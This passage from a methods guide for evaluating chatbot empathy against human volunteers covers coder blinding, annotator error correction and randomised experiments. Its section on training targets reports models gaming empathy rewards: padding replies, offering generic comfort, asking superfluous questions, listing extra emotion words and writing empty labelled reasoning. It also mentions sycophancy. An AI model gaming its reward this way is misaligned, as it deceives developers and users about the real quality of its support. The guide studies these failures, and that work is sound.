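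To blind the coders, the evaluator should mix human and AI replies in random order and remove signs of who wrote them, including names and any emojis or bulleted lists that could identify a chatbot. Asking coders afterwards to guess whether a human or an AI wrote each reply shows how well the blinding worked.

The evaluation should report reliability separately for each code. If nine codes have an alpha of 0.85 and the tenth has 0.15, the average is 0.78, the same as Gueorguieva and colleagues' average. That figure would look acceptable even if the tenth code were the one the charity cared about most.

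The sample for checking reliability should include replies from every kind of writer. Gueorguieva and colleagues used 50 human replies and 50 from GPT-4 Turbo, so their reliability figure doesn't directly cover Llama or Qwen. Evaluators should also search deliberately for examples of rare codes. Qwen 2.5, for example, asked a question in only about 1% of its replies.

### Checking an LLM annotator on both kinds of text

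An LLM annotator can code thousands of replies, but its accuracy on one kind of text may not carry over to another. In *Accuracy and empathy of AI-based conversational chatbots*, Shehab, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026) trained BERT, a smaller language model, on about 10,000 pairs of posts and replies from online mental health forums. The model reached 74% accuracy on forum replies kept out of its training. The team then used it to score 42 chatbot answers about jaw disorders, which eight dental specialists also rated.

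The specialists rated more than 20 answers as moderately empathic, but the classifier matched that rating on only a handful (the paper gives two in one place and four in another). The switch from human to AI text may not be the only reason, since the topic also changed and the classifier scored single sentences while the specialists judged whole answers. An answer can seem kind overall even if most of its sentences only explain what a jaw joint does. The specialists also had no practice session, and their agreement with each other was moderate (an intraclass correlation of 0.62).

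The evaluator should therefore hand-code a sample of volunteers' replies and a separate sample of the chatbot's, using the same unit as the main analysis, and measure the annotator's errors on each. Gueorguieva and colleagues pooled the two kinds of text in the F1 scores they published for Claude. Their instructions to Claude list "it's understandable that", a phrase chatbots often use, as an example of validation. A volunteer who writes "no wonder you're knackered" is also offering validation, but an annotator may find it harder to recognise.

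### Correcting the annotator's totals

The annotator's sensitivity and specificity both matter. Sensitivity is how often the annotator marks a tactic when a reply contains it, and specificity is how often the annotator leaves the tactic unmarked when a reply doesn't contain it.

Take 1,000 replies, of which 500 contain validation, and an annotator with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. It finds 400 of the 500 validating replies and wrongly marks 50 of the others. It therefore reports 450, or 45%, when the true figure is 50%. In general,

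reported share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving this for the true share gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language models that act as judges:

true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

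true share = (0.45 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.35 / 0.70 = 0.50

The size and direction of the error depend on how common the tactic is. With the same annotator, a true share of 10% is measured as 17%, and 90% as 73%. The annotator overstates tactics that occur in fewer than a third of replies and understates more common ones. A true gap of 80 percentage points between two writers shrinks to 56, or 0.7 times its true size. This factor, known as Youden's J, is the denominator of the correction. It is 1 for a perfect annotator and 0 for one whose labels carry no information.

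The correction adds uncertainty because the error rates are themselves estimates. Suppose the charity measured them on 50 replies with validation and 50 without. The corrected 50% would have a margin of error of about 10 points, even if the annotator had coded many thousands of replies. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to include this uncertainty. The researchers had GPT-5.4 judge whether pairs of peer-review comments were similar, and measured its error rates on 164 hand-labelled pairs. They then recalculated the corrected share 10,000 times, each time redrawing both the papers and the error rates at random, and took the middle 95% of the results.

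A very low reported share deserves particular suspicion. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an LLM judge that caught only about a fifth of the faults in AI agents' transactions, and concluded that a near-zero rate from such a judge is almost no evidence of the true rate. The same problem could easily arise with a code like dismissing someone's emotions, because the LLM judges tested earlier agreed poorly with experts on it.

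The hand-coded sample must also resemble the full set. If the evaluator searched for replies with rare tactics, the error rates need reweighting to match the mix in the full set. According to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), error rates from a convenience sample can make the correction wrong.

### How unequal errors create or hide a difference

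If the annotator makes errors at the same rates on human and AI text, the measured difference between them will be smaller than the real one but in the same direction. Unequal error rates are more dangerous because they can reverse the direction. In the table, the annotator misses validation more often in volunteers' replies than in AI replies.

| | Chatbot | Volunteers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.9 | 0.6 | |
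| Specificity | 0.9 | 0.9 | |
| **A false difference** | | | |
| True share with validation | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Reported share | 50% | 35% | 15 points |
| **A hidden difference** | | | |
| True share with validation | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| Reported share | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Correcting both groups with one pooled set of error rates can widen a false gap between them. Pooling equal numbers of validating replies from each group gives a sensitivity of 0.75. In the first case, the chatbot's corrected share is (0.50 + 0.9 − 1) / 0.65 = 62% and the volunteers' is (0.35 + 0.9 − 1) / 0.65 = 38%, which widens the false gap from 15 points to 23. With separate error rates, both corrected shares are 50%.

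Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem in real data, although the task was marking answers to biology questions and both sets of answers came from language models. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The raw labels of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and the correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind. Using separate error rates removed the confident wrong answer, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to be useful. The correction divides by the judge's J, which was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers, and dividing by such a small number magnifies every error.

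Another method, PPI++, works better with a weak annotator. It starts from the human coders' figure and uses the annotator only to adjust it. For example, suppose coders find validation in 48% of a random sample of volunteers' replies, and the annotator marks 44% of that sample but 46% of all volunteers' replies. The full set seems to contain slightly more validation than the sample, so the method raises the coders' 48% by a fraction of the two-point difference. That fraction is smaller when the annotator is worse. On the biology questions, PPI++ put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true lead. Fiedler advises evaluators to report J for each writer and to weaken their claims when it is low or differs much between writers.

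These methods can correct the percentage of replies that contain validation, but they can't correct the codes on an individual reply, so errors remain in the order of its tactics and in the link between its codes and its rating.

### Linking codes to ratings

Once each reply has both codes and ratings, the evaluator can test whether replies that use a certain tactic score higher, after adjusting for length and author. Coding errors weaken the measured link. With the annotator from the first example, 89% of the replies marked as validating actually validate (400 of 450), but so do 18% of the unmarked replies (100 of 550). If validation added one point to the rating and the annotator's errors were unrelated to the ratings, the average ratings of the two groups would differ by only 0.71 points.

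Even perfect codes would leave the cause uncertain, because writers who use a tactic may also be more skilled in other ways.

### Testing whether a tactic raises ratings

An experiment can separate the effect of the tactic from the effects of whatever usually accompanies it. The evaluator takes, say, 40 carers' messages with one reply to each, and writes a second version of every reply that differs only in the tactic. One version might end with "Try to take one evening a week for yourself", and the other might add "What are the nights like for you?" after it. Blind coders then check that nothing else has changed. Removing a sentence can make the rest of a reply harder to follow, for example by leaving a "that" with nothing to refer to.

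The added question also makes the reply longer. To control for this, a third version can replace the question with a sentence of similar length, such as "Many carers find that the nights are hard." But under the codebook, this sentence would count as information, so the test compares a question with information. No neutral sentence is available as a control, so the evaluator has to report what the tactic replaced.

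Raters should see only one version of any reply, chosen at random, with the question in about half of those they read. The analysis then fits a mixed-effects model:

rating = overall average + effect of the tactic + rater effect + message effect + remaining error

The rater effect accounts for people who score everything generously, and the message effect accounts for messages that are easier to answer well. Gueorguieva and colleagues used effects for raters and individual replies when they compared writers' empathy scores. Alalman and colleagues used a version for ordered categories, which doesn't assume that the step from 1 to 2 is the same size as the step from 4 to 5.

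The number of messages matters as much as the number of raters. Suppose asking a question raises a response's rating by 0.2 points on average, but the effect varies between messages with a standard deviation of 0.5. With four messages, this variation alone gives the average effect a standard error of 0.5 / √4 = 0.25, which is larger than the effect. With 40 messages, it drops to 0.08. Extra raters can't make up for too few messages. The statistical model should also let the effect of asking a question vary between messages.

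The earlier experiment that compared versions of a chatbot about smoking with and without reflections is close to this design, but it measured readiness and confidence to quit, not perceived empathy.

### Following outcomes

The charity ultimately wants carers to cope better, so it should follow them for weeks and measure something other than their opinion of the replies. It could record whether they arranged respite care, how much they slept or whether they saw a doctor about their own health. The analysis should still include carers who stop using the service, since the least satisfied may be the first to leave.

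Such a study has to be large. If 30% of carers who write to volunteers arrange respite care, detecting a rise to 40% with the chatbot would take about 350 carers in each group. A smaller charity may have to rely on ratings and codes alone, and should then not claim that the better-rated service helps people more.

### When the measure becomes a training target

Developers also use empathy measures to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, a scoring system grades them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may raise its score in ways nobody wanted, which researchers call reward hacking.

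In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a scoring model on pairs of replies to emotional messages, and it picked the preferred reply in 98% of test pairs. When they used its scores to train a chatbot, the chatbot's replies quickly grew to the maximum length. The scoring model had learned to reward length because the preferred replies in its training data were usually longer. Comparing each reply with a good reference answer delayed the problem but didn't remove it. A different scoring model, which reasoned in words before choosing, was much less prone to the problem, despite a lower score (93%) on a stricter version of the test. A scoring model's accuracy on a fixed test is therefore a poor guide to how well its scores will work as a training target.

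In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) at Tencent trained a small Qwen model using a simulated user's emotion score as the reward. DeepSeek-V3 played someone in trouble and updated the score, from 0 to 100, after each reply. Training raised the model's average final score from 13.3 to 79.2. DeepSeek-V3 also labelled the strategies in the replies, and by those labels praise and "deep empathy" became much more common while advice stayed rare.

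Wang and colleagues argue that the model didn't hack the reward, since its replies didn't simply get longer, but that rules out only one shortcut. The best version had to write out its reasoning before each reply. A version without this step still scored 61.7, although the team reports that such models tended to settle on generic lines such as "You're not alone". This version also became good at concrete suggestions, so reassurance may not explain the whole gain. But the simulated user apparently rewarded some comfort that would suit anyone, and counting praise can't show whether the person deserved it.

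Some of the tricks that raise a judge's scores can also be coded as good behaviour. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), models trained against a small LLM judge wrote very long replies, needlessly restated what the other person had said and asked superfluous questions. Under the ten-tactic codebook, the restatements would count as paraphrasing and the questions as questioning.

A model can also exploit a reward based directly on the labels. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) trained a model to name the emotions a person was showing, and the model began to list many emotion words because each extra guess raised its chance of a match. The team added penalties for long lists. Under one, a model that named 12 emotions when the correct answer had three would keep only a quarter of its reward. The task was emotion recognition rather than support, but Zhan and colleagues' model responded similarly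 to a reward for using many tactics in each turn.

*Empathy-R1* (2025) bases part of its reward only on whether four labelled steps of empathic reasoning are present, so empty text under the right labels would earn that part. A separate score for the quality of the answer makes this less of a problem.

In *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to choose support strategies over several turns. An LLM scored its replies on empathy, information, naturalness and strategy, with strategy making up 40% of the reward. The model chose the same strategy as the human supporter in 65.1% of turns on one dataset, compared with 61.2% for Claude 3.5. The paper reports no gaming. But matching the label "question" shows only that the model asked something where the human supporter did, and the supporter's choice may not have been the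 best.

Correcting one failure can also produce its opposite. In *FIGS*, a prompt that stressed factual accuracy cut GPT-6 Astra's rate of sycophantic failures from 27.4% to 3.1%. Across the models tested, the same prompt also made responses more likely to withhold validation that the user's situation warranted, and about half of these new failures were severe. A developer who tracked only sycophancy would have missed them.

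*Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to make the target harder to game by writing new scoring criteria for each turn, since someone who first needs comfort may later need a plan. This improved scores on several benchmarks under three LLM judges. The paper warns that such a reward can make a model more persuasive as well as more supportive. Whatever the training target, developers should keep some codes and human raters out of training and use them only for the final test.

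### What coding costs

A codebook can miss behaviour that its designers didn't expect. Gueorguieva and colleagues hired writers mainly from North America and Europe, and they acknowledge that their ten tactics may leave out ways of expressing empathy from other cultures. An "other" code helps reveal such gaps. If coders use it far more for volunteers than for the chatbot, the codebook is undercounting what the volunteers do. Coders who share the carers' backgrounds will also notice things outsiders overlook, such as a religious phrase that is a routine kindness in one community and presumptuous in another.

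Presence codes can also make a poorly judged reply look supportive. *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation* (2026) found that a model taught less and offered more emotional support as its estimate of a user's distress rose. The model tended to overestimate distress. In a scenario about teenage pregnancy, praise could replace the concrete guidance the user might be asking for. A count of supportive tactics would rise as the conversation became less useful.

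Two coders who each spend ten minutes per reply need 133 hours between them to code 400 replies, not counting training or discussion. At $30 an hour, the top rate among the writers Gueorguieva and colleagues hired, that costs $4,000, and experienced clinicians would cost more. Some of the coding has to be repeated for every new version of the chatbot, because the annotator's old error rates may not apply to it. An evaluator with little money should code fewer behaviours well, starting with the ones that could change the decision.

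### Which measure suits which question

| Question | Main measure | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Do users feel understood? | Recipients' ratings, with the author disclosed | How many users gave low ratings or left |
| Which wording seems more empathic? | Blind ratings of replies of similar length | Whether raters guessed the author |
| What does the chatbot do more or less often than people? | Tactics per reply and per 100 words | Reliability of each code, on human and AI text separately |
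| Do its replies all follow one pattern? | Sequences of tactics across many replies | How varied individual human writers are |
| Has an update changed its behaviour? | The same codes on replies to the same messages | The annotator's errors on the new version |
| Does a tactic raise ratings? | Randomised versions of the same replies | Whether there are enough different messages |
| Does it validate what it shouldn't? | Codes for what each reply validates and whether the facts support it | Whether it also withholds deserved validation |
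| Does the support help? | A randomised comparison of later outcomes | Whether the outcome is more than an opinion of the service |
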